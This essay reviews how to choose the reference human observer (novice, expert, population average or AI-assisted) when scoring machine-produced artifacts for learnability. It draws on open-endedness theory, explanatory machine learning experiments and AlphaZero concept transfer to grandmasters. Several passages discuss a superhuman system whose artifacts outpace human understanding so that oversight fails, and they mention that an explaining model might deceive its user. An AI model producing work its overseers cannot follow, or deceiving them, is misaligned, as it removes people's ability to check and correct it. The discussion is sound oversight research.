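# Choosing the Reference Human Observer When Scoring Machine Artifacts for Learnability

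## What scoring for learnability means and why an observer must be chosen

Scoring for learnability means rating what a machine produces by how much a person can learn from it. Some AI systems steadily produce strategies, proofs, programs or designs, which can be correct and useful even if nobody understands why they work. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, won with moves that professionals would have thought improbable. The operator of such a system could set it to release only products people can learn from, but would need a score and a cut-off to do so.

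The literature calls these products artifacts. An artifact is anything a machine system produces that a person might study, and its learnability is how far studying it improves that person's ability to predict, apply or reproduce what it contains. The score therefore depends on who the person is. A proof in number theory may teach a number theorist a great deal and a dentist nothing, and a good rule of thumb for beginners will usually teach an expert nothing. The real or modeled person against whom one scores is the reference observer. There are four main candidates:

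- a novice, who has no training in the artifact's domain;
- a domain expert, who has years of it;
- a population average, meaning the mean score over a group of people with different skills;
- an AI-assisted observer, who studies or judges the artifact with the help of an AI system.

### Novelty and learnability

Learnability has a formal definition in research on open-endedness, the property of a process that keeps producing new and interesting things, as biological evolution does. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a system open-ended for an observer when the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer. A system S produces artifacts one after another, numbered by time. An observer O builds a statistical model from the artifacts up to time t and uses it to predict any later artifact,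 number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how far that prediction misses. E before the loss means its expected value, the average over whatever is random in the system's output.

Novelty is the condition

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". Freeze the observer's knowledge at any time t and pick any later artifact T. Somewhere further on there must be an artifact T′ that this frozen observer would predict even worse.

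Learnability is the condition

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability requires the observer's expected loss on a fixed artifact T to fall as the history grows from t to t′. This condition can hold alongside novelty, because novelty compares different artifacts while the history stays fixed.

Taken literally, the learnability condition is strict, because every additional artifact has to help with every later one. Hughes and colleagues suggest a milder version, which only requires the probability that more history fails to lower the loss to stay below some small number δ. Something like this version seems unavoidable for human readers, since one bad chapter can confuse a person for a while.

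Two examples illustrate why the definition needs both novelty and learnability. When a television shows only random static, the observer learns at first as their model approaches the uniform distribution behind the static. After that, single dots remain unpredictable, but the expected loss stops growing, so the novelty is gone. If a remote control switches the television from time to time to an arbitrary new distribution, each switch may bring novelty, and an observer who wanted only surprise would keep watching forever. But the old channels carry no information about the next one, so a longer history does not lower the loss, and the television is not learnable.

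The observer's loss determines what counts as interesting, so the definition has no separate term for it. A research student reading another laboratory's papers will care about a new method but not the font, so the student's loss counts errors about the method and ignores those about the font. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise an observer could discard the artifacts, invent better ones and declare the system open-ended. Choosing an observer therefore means choosing both what the person already knows and which errors count for them.

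### The observer as a free parameter

Hughes and colleagues use the example of a system that designs aircraft to illustrate how open-endedness depends on the observer. A mouse might find the designs novel but cannot grasp the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them novel and can learn from them. A superintelligent alien with a vast knowledge of aerospace can understand every design but may find none of them new. Although all three observe the same designs, the system is open-ended only for the student.

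The paper also has a more ordinary example than the mouse and the alien. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned from the rules of the game without human data, passes through many strategies during training. An average Go player finds these strategies novel earlier in training than an expert does. At some point, AlphaZero's style becomes so strange that the average player can no longer work out how to improve their own game by studying it, and AlphaZero is no longer learnable for that player. An oracle who already knew the perfect strategy would never find AlphaZero novel.

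Observers differ in their time horizon and memory as well as their skill. Any real observer has a limited time horizon, which the paper writes as τ, and a system can be open-ended up to τ and no further. The paper's example is AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its novelty starts to level off after about a month of training, so someone who watches for a week and someone who watches for a year would reach different verdicts on whether it is open-ended. Someone who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles in a sensible order will learn from them until their memory is full. Once they have forgotten what a derivative is, the article on the chain rule becomes harder again, and having read more articles no longer helps. A usable description of a reference observer would then have to include how long the person has and how much they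 can retain, as well as what they know at the start.

Hughes and colleagues call the choice of observer a "free parameter" of their definition. They allow any observer so that the definition can cover biological evolution and systems beyond human ability, and so that one can ask whether a system is open-ended for any observer at all. They put human observers first, partly because the aim is to produce things of value to people and partly for safety. A superhuman system may have a far larger memory than any person and could go on judging itself open-ended long after people could no longer follow it. People overseeing such a system need to understand, at least in part, the significance of what it produces. If the artifacts become too hard for them to understand, oversight fails and, by the definition, the system is no longer open-ended for humans.

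The paper does not say which human a system must be learnable to. The same Go program is not equally learnable to an average player and an expert. A rule that a system must stay learnable to humans could mean that amateurs can follow it or that a few professionals can, and these are very different demands.

Later work has the same gap. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the safety of open-ended AI, adopts the definition and in one place describes the artifacts as learnable to humans, but its formal version refers only to an observer. Much of the paper's argument depends on who that observer is. It defines the estimated risk of a future artifact as the expected harm given what the observer currently knows, so two observers can assign different risks to the same artifact. It also points out that novelty, as defined, guarantees that less predictable artifacts will keep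 appearing whatever an observer knows today, and that a judgment of safety made now may not hold for them. Among its proposed remedies are complexity budgets, which limit how much may change from one artifact to the next so that human oversight can keep up. Such a budget needs a unit for measuring change, and a change that is small for an expert may be very large for a layperson.

The choice of observer matters because people have limited time and computing power, and observers with such limits can keep disagreeing about which systems are open-ended. Hughes and colleagues consider reasonable observers whose predictions come to approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that gives more weight to simpler computable explanations. Those observers would eventually agree, but limited observers may not. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give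 the example of a strong pseudorandom number generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of digits. The digits look like pure chance to anyone who has a realistic amount of computation and lacks the seed, but someone with the seed can reproduce every digit. They propose a measure called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with bounded computation can extract from data, and it changes with the bound.

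Schmidhuber (2008) had already argued in *Driven by Compression Progress* that data is interesting to a limited observer only while that observer is getting better at predicting or compressing it. On this view, interest is temporary and depends on the learner and its stage of learning.

Hughes and colleagues note that once the observer is fixed, the definition becomes objective, and researchers can run experiments on how well people predict the system's output. The difficulty lies in choosing the observer before the experiment.

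### From a sequence to a single artifact

The definition applies to a sequence. Its inequalities range over all times t and all artifacts T, so they can't be used to judge a single proof or design. A filter has to judge individual artifacts, so the definition must be adapted to score them.

Research on training curricula for AI agents has long scored items individually. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) assess each training environment by whether the agent still has room to improve on it, whether the agent can efficiently learn to do so, and whether the solution is consistent with those of other environments. Hughes and colleagues build on this work but point out that it defines learnability for a single environment, while they define it for a whole sequence.

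*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple formula for the same purpose. If the agent solves a training level in a fraction p of its attempts, the level's learnability is p(1 − p). The factor p is the chance that the agent gets a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. The product is zero for levels the agent always or never solves, and it peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Rutherford and colleagues found that the scores then in common use tended to favor levels the agent had already mastered, and that training on levels with a high p(1 − p) worked better in four test domains. More recent work still uses the formula, for instance *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026).

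A weakness of p(1 − p) for human learners is that it forecasts learning from their present success rate, without checking what happens after study. A person who guesses at yes-or-no questions has p = 0.5, which gives the top score even with no prospect of learning.

Ren (2026), in *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable*, measures the change directly. One model generates an image, and a second model, the Appraiser, studies it for a few training steps. The score is based on how far the Appraiser's prediction error drops, from L₀ before study to L_T after it. In one test, Ren used an Appraiser trained on handwritten digits to compare Korean characters with digits blended with random noise. Ren chose blends that the Appraiser at first predicted about as badly as the Korean characters, so the two could be distinguished by the drop in error but not by initial unfamiliarity. The Appraiser soon got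 better at predicting the Korean characters and hardly improved on the blends. The raw drop still scored very noisy images too highly, so Ren added terms that favor a moderate error at the start and a low one at the end. Ren also states that the definition is relative to the observer, so the same artifact can be creative for one and familiar or unlearnable for another. All the observers in these experiments were neural networks.

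Carried over to people, the idea becomes the learning gain:

learning gain = performance on unseen problems after studying the artifact − performance without it

An artifact passes if its gain for the reference observer reaches a pass mark fixed beforehand. The test uses unseen problems to distinguish learning from memorization, because a student who memorizes a proof could predict every line of it and still be unable to prove anything else. Ren's Appraiser, by contrast, studies one image and then faces the same image again, and Ren uses "learning" and "memorization" interchangeably.

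An objection to the original definition supports the same conclusion. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) observe that an agent can keep generating novel and learnable policies without acquiring any information that improves its performance. They instead propose the bit-equivalent, the smallest amount of information about an environment needed to choose actions with a given expected reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep this quantity growing in proportion to time. If there are only finitely many actions, for example, it cannot grow without limit, because a bounded amount of information is enough to identify any one of them. Their definition does not use an outside observer, so it cannot test whether people are keeping up. But the objection is sound, and the learning gain partly answers it by counting performance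 on problems rather than predictive success alone, provided the problems are worth solving.

The adaptation scores each artifact by itself, from the same starting point, so it gives low scores to artifacts that are valuable mainly as preparation for later ones. The definition for sequences could account for that value. However, measuring the learning gain partly replaces the novelty condition, because an observer gains nothing from what they already know.

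### Experts, laypeople or no people at all

The choice of observer had come up years earlier, under another name, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Researchers were then claiming that their models were interpretable, often based on little more than a feeling that they would know interpretability when they saw it. To make the testing of explanations more rigorous, Doshi-Velez and Kim divided the possible tests into three kinds.

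Application-grounded tests use real people on real tasks. If a model is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors should use it to diagnose patients, and the baseline is how well explanations from other humans help them. Human-grounded tests use simplified tasks that laypeople can do. In one such task, a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. Functionally-grounded tests use no people. The researcher optimizes a formal property, such as the model's sparsity, as a stand-in for clarity.

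Doshi-Velez and Kim presented this largely as a trade-off between cost and relevance. Experts are expensive and hard to recruit, laypeople are cheaper, and a formula costs even less. But choosing a kind of test also means choosing an observer. A result from laypeople on a toy task is a result about novices, and Doshi-Velez and Kim listed whether it carries over to doctors among their open problems. They suggested that it might not, because an expert may prefer a larger and more sophisticated model that confirms known facts over a smaller and more opaque one. Observers also differ in how much time they have, from moments for a clinician at the bedside to possibly days for a scientist. Doshi-Velez and Kim advised matching the claim to the test. Someone who claims that specialists can learn from an artifact should test specialists, as one study did with chess grandmasters.

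Testing without people has become more tempting now that language models can judge artifacts. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents that leave artifacts for one another, an "AI Anthropologist" scored each artifact's novelty against those that already existed, and most scored zero. Hughes and colleagues list three practical methods for assessing open-endedness: direct human feedback, language models as judges, and a statistical model that learns to predict the artifacts. Only the first needs people. A proxy observer is a model or program that stands in for the human during scoring. Someone must still choose which human it stands in for, because a model that imitates an expert's judgment will approve different artifacts from one that imitates a beginner's. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought tests without people were most appropriate where earlier experiments with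 people had validated the proxy, and that still seems the right condition.

The AI-assisted observer has no clear place in the 2017 scheme. Been Kim, one of its two authors, later worked with Hewitt and colleagues on *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), which proposes conversations in which a language model infers what its user knows and uses that to help the user understand the model, possibly including concepts that no human yet has. They admit that this is hard to evaluate, because the user's replies are part of the procedure being tested, and they think it less suitable for high-stakes settings in which the model might deceive. A good score would also reflect the person and the model together, so whoever does the scoring must decide whether to test them together or apart.

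### An invented example

The figures below are invented. Suppose a system has produced four artifacts about scheduling deliveries. P is a short rule of thumb that every professional already uses. Q is a refinement that makes sense only to someone who knows the standard methods. R is a strategy that overturns the usual rules, and beginners who copy it without understanding when it applies do worse than before. S is a program so tangled that nobody learns anything from it. The pass mark is a learning gain of 0.20, on a scale where 1 means going from no correct answers to all of them.

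| Reference observer | P | Q | R | S | Passing artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.35 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0 | P |
| Domain experts | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | Q, R |
| Mean of 60% novices and 40% experts | 0.222 | 0.132 | 0.21 | 0 | P, R |
| Novices, tested with an AI tutor | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.05 | P, Q, R |
| The same novices, tested later without it | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | P |

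No artifact in the table passes with both novices and experts. P fails with the experts because they already know it and gain only 0.03 from it. Raising the reference observer from novice to expert, perhaps to let more difficult work through, therefore also rejects the material from which beginners learn most. A system tuned to such a score would not be rewarded for producing that material. If the purpose is to keep out only what experts cannot follow, the filter needs a second test of whether they understand the artifact, since a gain near zero can mean that they find it either obvious or impenetrable. The experts gain almost the same amount from P, which they find obvious, as from S, which they find impenetrable.

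With a tutor, the novices reach the pass mark on P, Q and R, the longest list in the table. Most of the improvement disappears when the tutor is removed. Q falls from 0.28 to 0.05 and R from 0.25 to 0.10, although the novices still end up slightly ahead with R, whereas unaided study had left them behind. Trials of AI tutors measure this retained learning, meaning what learners can still do by themselves, with real students. The 0.05 for S is also doubtful. Nobody learns from S unaided, so the gain may come from the tutor working on the test problems. If so, it would disappear if the comparison novices, who had not seen the artifact, also had a tutor.

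Under the mean, R passes with 0.21 although 60% of the group are worse at the task after studying it, because the experts' large gain outweighs the novices' loss. The result also depends on the mix of novices and experts. With fewer than about 38% experts, R would fail, and with more than about 47%, P would fail. In an evenly split group, only R would pass, even though it makes half the group worse at the task. One remedy is to keep the mean but also require that no subgroup gets worse by studying the artifact. With 60% novices and 40% experts, this would reject R and still pass P.

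## Novices: laypeople taught by machine-learned rules

The idea of judging a machine by what people learn from it is older than the research on open-endedness. In 1988 Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed three criteria for learning systems. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. The strong criterion also requires it to output what it has learned in symbolic form, such as written rules. The ultra-strong criterion further requires it to teach those rules to a person, who must then perform better than someone who has studied only the training data.

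Checking the ultra-strong criterion requires testing people. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, found no documented attempt to apply it in the thirty years after Michie proposed it, and ran the first test themselves. Members of the same group have since run similar experiments on other tasks, mostly with students and people recruited online. Few of these participants knew anything about the task beforehand, so the experiments show fairly well what happens when the reference observer is a novice.

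### The test

The researchers draw two groups at random from the same population. One group, H₁, briefly studies a set of examples E. The other, H₂, briefly studies M(E), an explanation of what the learning program M worked out from those examples. Everyone then answers new cases without looking back at the material. Muggleton and colleagues defined the mean score for each kind of study, and Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, took the difference and called it the explanatory effect:

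E_ex = mean score of H₂ after studying M(E) − mean score of H₁ after studying E

The explanation is beneficial if E_ex is above zero and harmful if it is below, provided the difference is statistically significant.

This is the learning gain with a demanding baseline, because the comparison group also studies. The machine's output has to teach people more than they would have worked out for themselves in the meantime. If the examples are easy to generalize from, even a clear and correct rule will score about zero. That seems reasonable for a filter, because people who never see the machine's output can still learn in other ways.

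### An invented chemistry

Muggleton and colleagues used inductive logic programming, in which a program searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples and background facts. Participants had to work out what "exothermic" meant in an invented chemistry. The problem had the same structure as a family tree, and "exothermic" corresponded to "grandparent". The learning program, Metagol, found four short rules for it.

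Of 22 students who first tried to learn the concept from examples alone, 13 tried to write down the rule and one got it right. The 21 who did not find it averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the test questions, and 5.24 after reading Metagol's rules. Some of that rise could be practice, since the same students took both tests. A cleaner comparison is with a second group of 21 students, who read the rules without first trying to find them and averaged 4.33. The unaided average also leaves out the student who found the rule and scored full marks. Including that student raises it to about 2.0, which still leaves a large gain of 4.33 − 2.0 = 2.33 points, or a third of the scale.

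The students were novices in the chemistry, as anyone would have been, but they were cognitive science undergraduates with a good background in logic and in Prolog, the language the rules were written in. A layperson without that background might have learned nothing from the same four lines. So a description of a novice has to cover their knowledge of the notation as well as the domain.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that the length of a rule is a poor guide to its difficulty. In that experiment, 78 students who had taken at least one Prolog course answered questions about four family relations. Averages calculated from the published results are about 6.2 out of 7 for "great-grandparent", whose longest definition takes eight lines, but only 4.2 for "ancestor", whose definition takes four. The definition of "ancestor" is recursive, which means it refers to itself, so readers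 have to apply it repeatedly and keep track of the steps. The students always saw "ancestor" last and may have been tired, but tiredness alone is unlikely to explain a two-point gap.

### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues studied both kinds of difficulty, length and mental work, with a simple game. They began with noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect in any of three samples. They thought this was because the adults already knew the game and the explanations overwhelmed the middle-school pupils. So they disguised it as the Island Game, which has the same structure but which few people would recognise. Players claim nine territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three pieces of the same resource.

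A program learned rules for positions that the player can win in one, two or three moves. A pair is two of the three pieces needed to win, with the third still free. Under the two-move rule, the player looks for a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none, because the opponent can then block only one. Under the three-move rule, the player looks for a move that creates one pair and leads, after the opponent's reply, to a position where the two-move rule applies.

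The participants were 90 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The main analysis covered the 58 whose starting scores were close to the average. Half of them practiced on examples with the correct answers, and the other half also received explanations in words and pictures.

| Position | Length of the rule | Less mental work than solving without it? | Effect of the explanations |
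|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | 1 clause | No | No significant effect |
| Win in two moves | 2 clauses | Yes | Beneficial (p = .028) |
| Win in three moves | 7 clauses | Yes | Harmful (p = .005) |

A clause is a single logical statement, roughly one line of the program. The three-move rule is correct, but people who studied it played those positions worse.

To account for this pattern, Ai and colleagues proposed a "cognitive window" with two limits. One concerns the length of the rule. They assume that a learner searches through possible rules of a given size, and that a group can only manage a search space up to

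B = mⁿ · p^((1+j)n)

Here n is the largest number of clauses that everyone in the group can understand, m is the number of templates for a clause, p is the number of basic concepts, and j is the largest number of conditions in a clause. In the game, m is 4 and both p and j are 2. These values give about a thousand possible rules for n = 2, about a million for n = 4, and 34 billion for the seven clauses of the three-move rule. The conjecture is that E_ex will be negative if a rule belongs to a space larger than B. The suggested reason is that people learn part of the rule and act on that part.

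The other limit is the mental work of applying the rule. The researchers list everything a person would have to keep in mind at each step and count the symbols. A board with nine cells, for example, counts as 10 symbols, one for the board and one for each cell. They compare the total with the total for solving the same problem from the basic rules of the game. If the learned rule doesn't lower the total, they expect no benefit. The one-move rule fails this test because it only tells people to look for a winning move, which they would do anyway. The two-move rule passes because counting pairs is easier than thinking ahead.

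An artifact therefore passes for novices if it is short enough for them to take in whole and applying it is easier than working out the answer without it. Once somebody has measured n for a group, a computer can check both conditions, so the window could serve as a proxy observer.

It would need more validation first. The two limits are conditions for failure, so a rule inside the window may still teach nothing. The formulas also apply only to a simple class of logic programs, and it is not obvious how to count the clauses in an aircraft design. Most importantly, the researchers estimated n from the same experiment that the window is supposed to explain. They asked participants to write down their strategies and looked at how much of the three-move rule the descriptions covered. The crowdworkers seemed to reach their limit at about two clauses and a small group of university students at about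 four. The harm from the seven-clause rule fits these estimates but isn't an independent test of them.

These estimates are rough, but they matter for the choice of observer. A rule of three or four clauses would be within the students' limit but beyond the crowdworkers', even though both groups were new to the Island Game.

### The order of lessons

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, applied the window to a new task, sorting. Participants used an on-screen balance scale to arrange pictures of fruit by weight. One lesson taught them to merge two sorted rows, and another to sort a whole row. The explanations covered only merging, and the researchers calculated that using the explained rule took no less work than solving the problem unaided. They therefore expected no benefit on the merging test, and found none. This is weak support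 for the window because the analysis covered only 79 people in four groups, and groups of about 20 are often too small to detect a modest benefit.

The order of the lessons did matter. People who learned merging first were better at sorting than people who had the same lessons in reverse order (p = .001). Part of this difference may be a memory effect, because everyone took the sorting test last. Those who had learned merging first went straight from sorting practice to the test, while the others had the merging lesson in between.

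If the effect is real, a filter that tests each artifact on new recruits would undervalue the merging lesson. It would also reject artifacts that build on earlier ones, because new recruits haven't seen the earlier artifacts. The sessions were also short, with the chemistry experiment taking about 20 minutes and the game researchers limiting the number of questions to stay within an hour. A filter built on such sessions would limit a system to what a layperson can learn from scratch in an hour, which rules out nearly all of mathematics.

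### Fault-finding in circuits

In the earlier studies, experts had to design new templates for every domain to turn the learned rules into explanations. This would be impractical for a system that keeps producing new artifacts. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) therefore tried explanations written by language models.

The task was to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. Each circuit had batteries, lightbulbs and numbered gates, exactly one of which was broken. A test consists of supplying power at some point in the circuit. If the bulb lights up, the fault lies before that point, and otherwise it lies after it. The best first test splits the possible faults as evenly as possible. If p is the share of possible faults in the smaller group, the expected information from the test, in bits, is

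H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit of information, and one that splits them one and seven yields about 0.54 bits. The researchers scored each answer by this measure, rescaled so that the best available test got 1 and a useless one got 0.

A logic program called Hopper learned the strategy from example circuits. Two language models specialized in code then translated its rules into plain English, and a third model combined their versions into one explanation. Three models scored the candidate explanations, and the researchers checked the top quarter by hand, putting correctness ahead of the score. Several high-scoring explanations for one lesson made the critical error of ignoring the circuit's structure.

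The researchers recruited 150 people online and excluded six for taking too long. Of the remaining 144, 40 studied by themselves, 62 received the model-written explanations, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. All three groups got feedback on their practice answers, with visual highlights for the two groups that received explanations. Everyone then answered 15 questions: five on circuits, five on finding a clog in a system of water pipes, and five on finding a number in an ordered list. The same halving strategy works for all three problems, so the pipe and list questions tested whether people could transfer what they had learned.

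The planned analysis found no significant difference between the groups in any domain (p = .32 for circuits, .85 for water pipes and .41 for lists), so the trial gives no evidence that either kind of explanation helped laypeople in general. The explanations may still have helped, because with groups of 40 and 62, a comparison of two means has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.57 standard deviations and would often miss a smaller one.

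Ai and colleagues then looked separately at the 56 people who had done best on the first question. In this group, those given expert-written explanations scored 1.08 standard deviations higher on circuits than those who studied alone (p = .046) and 0.97 higher than those given model-written explanations (p = .038). Model-written explanations made no detectable difference compared with studying alone (p = .75). The researchers report no similar benefit for the other 88 participants.

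This exploratory finding is best treated as a lead, because one question is a crude measure of ability and the three groups averaged fewer than 20 people each, out of 56 in total. Splitting them further by reading time gave less consistent results. For lists, the expert-written texts had an advantage among strong starters who read slowly. For water pipes, they had an advantage among those who read quickly, and only on the harder questions. Testing enough subgroups will produce some significant results by chance.

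Still, the result is plausible given how the two kinds of explanation differed. In the lesson on choosing a test, the expert used 38 words to tell readers to note the sizes of the two groups for each possible test and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The model-written version gives the same rule in more than 300 words. It has four named tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator", and a five-step procedure for using them. In terms of the cognitive window, a reader may need more effort to follow this text than to work out the answer.

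The models that wrote these explanations date from around the beginning of 2025. Today's models are far stronger, so the trial provides little evidence of how well they could teach the same lesson.

### Ratings by model judges

The circuit trial also tested using models to judge the explanations, a shortcut that would appeal to anyone operating a filter. The model judges rated explanations from the full procedure above most of those that a single model wrote directly from the rules. They also rated them above the hand-made templates from the game and sorting studies, which they marked down for lacking accessibility and educational value. Yet real learners did no better with the selected explanations than with self-study, and one of the templates had taught people to win in two moves.

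This evidence is less direct than it may sound. Those comparisons did not include the short expert-written texts from the trial, which the judges used as reference answers, and nobody tested the new explanations of the Island Game on people. The trial does show that a high rating did not guarantee learning. The scoring instructions help to explain why. Under them, the judges had to consider depth, creativity and level of detail as well as helpfulness, relevance and accuracy. A 38-word rule will not score well on depth and detail, even if it is all a learner needs.

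The judges were not reliable on correctness either. One explanation's method was to count the gates before and after each test point along a single path, which gives wrong answers when the circuit branches. DeepSeek R1, which had written the explanation, gave it an 8, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave it a 6. o3-mini gave it the highest score, a 9, and had written none of the explanations, so a preference for its own work cannot explain that score.

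Other studies have compared model judges with human ones. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), model ratings of tutoring responses correlated fairly well with those of eight experienced tutors (0.71 overall, where 1 is perfect agreement on the ranking). Agreement was closer on how caring a response was (0.79) than on how useful it was (0.54). In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a model judge gave several lesson-design systems nearly the same marks and distinguished between them less well than expert teachers did. The paper also lists a preference for longer outputs as a known bias of such judges. But even perfect agreement with teachers would only show that a model can predict teachers' opinions, and teachers can be wrong about what their students will learn.

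Few researchers measure the learning itself. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra et al., 2026) reviews 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Of these, 87.5% rated the quality of the teaching, while 38.6% measured any later result, such as learners' performance on a task. A filter that relied on ratings would also fail to measure learning. Ratings may still be useful for discarding the worst explanations with little effort, as long as real novices decide what passes.

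### What a novice observer lets through

With novices as the reference, the grandparent rule and the two-move rule pass because they are short and replace a search that people do badly by themselves. The one-move rule fails because people don't need it, and the three-move rule fails because they can't take it in.

The three-move rule is the best argument for testing on novices. It would have passed a check for correctness, because it is correct, and an expert reader might well have approved it too. Only a test on ordinary players revealed that it made them worse. Testing on novices protects people who will act on a machine's advice without training and who may learn only part of it. It does much less for specialists, because a system that had to satisfy novices would have no reason to produce anything that requires years of preparation, and specialists' understanding of what such systems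 can do would stop growing.

Novices can also fail because of the explanation. In the circuit trial, both groups that received explanations were taught the same strategy, and only the text differed. If the result for strong starters holds up, the same artifact would pass with one text and fail with the other. An operator should therefore try more than one explanation, including a very short one, before rejecting an artifact as unlearnable.

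The word "novice" is too broad to serve as a specification. Two of the studies narrowed it by concentrating on people near the average. The game study analyzed 58 of 90 crowdworkers, selected by starting score, and the sorting study analyzed 79 of 124 people, selected by a reasoning test. This makes effects easier to detect, but the results don't show what happens to the weakest learners, who may most need protection. The circuit trial kept nearly everyone and found no overall effect, but possibly a large benefit for the 39% who started strongest. A filter based on all 144 people would have rejected the expert-written explanations, while one based on the strongest starters would have accepted them.

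A usable specification would say what the novices already know, whether they can read the notation, how long they may study and how well they do on the task at the start. Starting performance is easy to measure, but the test should have more than one question. The operator could then set a pass mark for each band of starting scores and decide openly which band has to pass.

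## Domain experts: grandmasters taught AlphaZero's chess concepts

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four chess grandmasters, who all hold or have held a world championship title. Unlike crowdworkers, these players already know nearly everything their field can teach them. According to the paper's 2023 preprint, one had an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, between 2600 and 2700, and the other three had ratings between 2700 and 2800. Only about one in 25,000 internationally ranked players is that strong.

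### From AlphaZero's network to a chess puzzle

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. The search ends with one preferred line of play and many inferior ones. For every position, the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. To find one, they look for a vector v that separates the preferred line from an inferior one:

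minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for all t ≤ T

Here z⁺ₜ is the activations t moves into the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is those at the same point in the inferior line, and T is the length of the lines. The product v · z measures how strongly a position shows the concept, so the inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong at every point in the preferred line as at the same point in the inferior one. In practice the inequality needs a margin, since a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reverse the inequality. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping it small leaves most entries at zero, which removes information the concept does not need.

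This method needs no human labels, so it can find ideas that have no name. But the result is a vector, which no chess player can read, so the researchers look for other positions in which the same vector separates the preferred line from inferior ones. Each position becomes a puzzle, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero's bishop ends up on the same square, but first takes a detour that provokes Black into pushing a pawn in front of the king. A few moves later White can give up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, which together count as six. White stands better after this sacrifice because the pawn push created a weakness, without which White would be lost.

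### A machine student, chosen first

Many of the vectors were not useful as lessons because they represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove them.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn a concept. The student was a checkpoint of AlphaZero, a copy saved earlier in training. The researchers chose the latest checkpoint that agreed with the finished AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. They trained it to imitate AlphaZero on some of the concept's puzzles and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

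So a machine served as the reference observer before any human saw a puzzle. It could play chess, and the researchers picked it because it had not learned the concept. It had the same design as its teacher and learned by adjusting its weights over dozens of passes through the examples. Such a student might pick up patterns that no person could and miss ideas that a person would grasp from one remark. The researchers acknowledge that teaching an AI may differ from teaching people.

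The grandmasters' results are evidence about the first kind of error but not the second, because nobody showed them a concept that the machine student had failed to learn. How many of the rejected 97.6% a person could have learned is therefore unknown, and the machine student lacked the validation that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended for proxies. A simple remedy would be to include a few rejected concepts in the human test.

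The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran grandmaster games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from either set:

novelty = error when rebuilding v from human games − error when rebuilding v from AlphaZero's games

A concept passed if this difference was positive however many directions the researchers used. This second filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had survived the first. Of every 1,000 candidates, 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both. The researchers had also drawn the concepts from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so these were ideas that AlphaZero itself learned late. The two versions were 75 Elo points apart, which means the stronger would score about 61% against the weaker.

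The novelty test used yet another observer, the record of grandmaster play as represented in AlphaZero's network. An idea can be missing from that record because nobody has thought of it, or because players know it and distrust it. Together, the two filters select ideas that are new compared with grandmasters' games and that a half-trained network can learn. Only the last step tested whether grandmasters can learn them too.

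### Eleven more puzzles

Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They never received names or descriptions of the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study | Extra puzzles | Rise in share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
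| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 1 | 0.09 |

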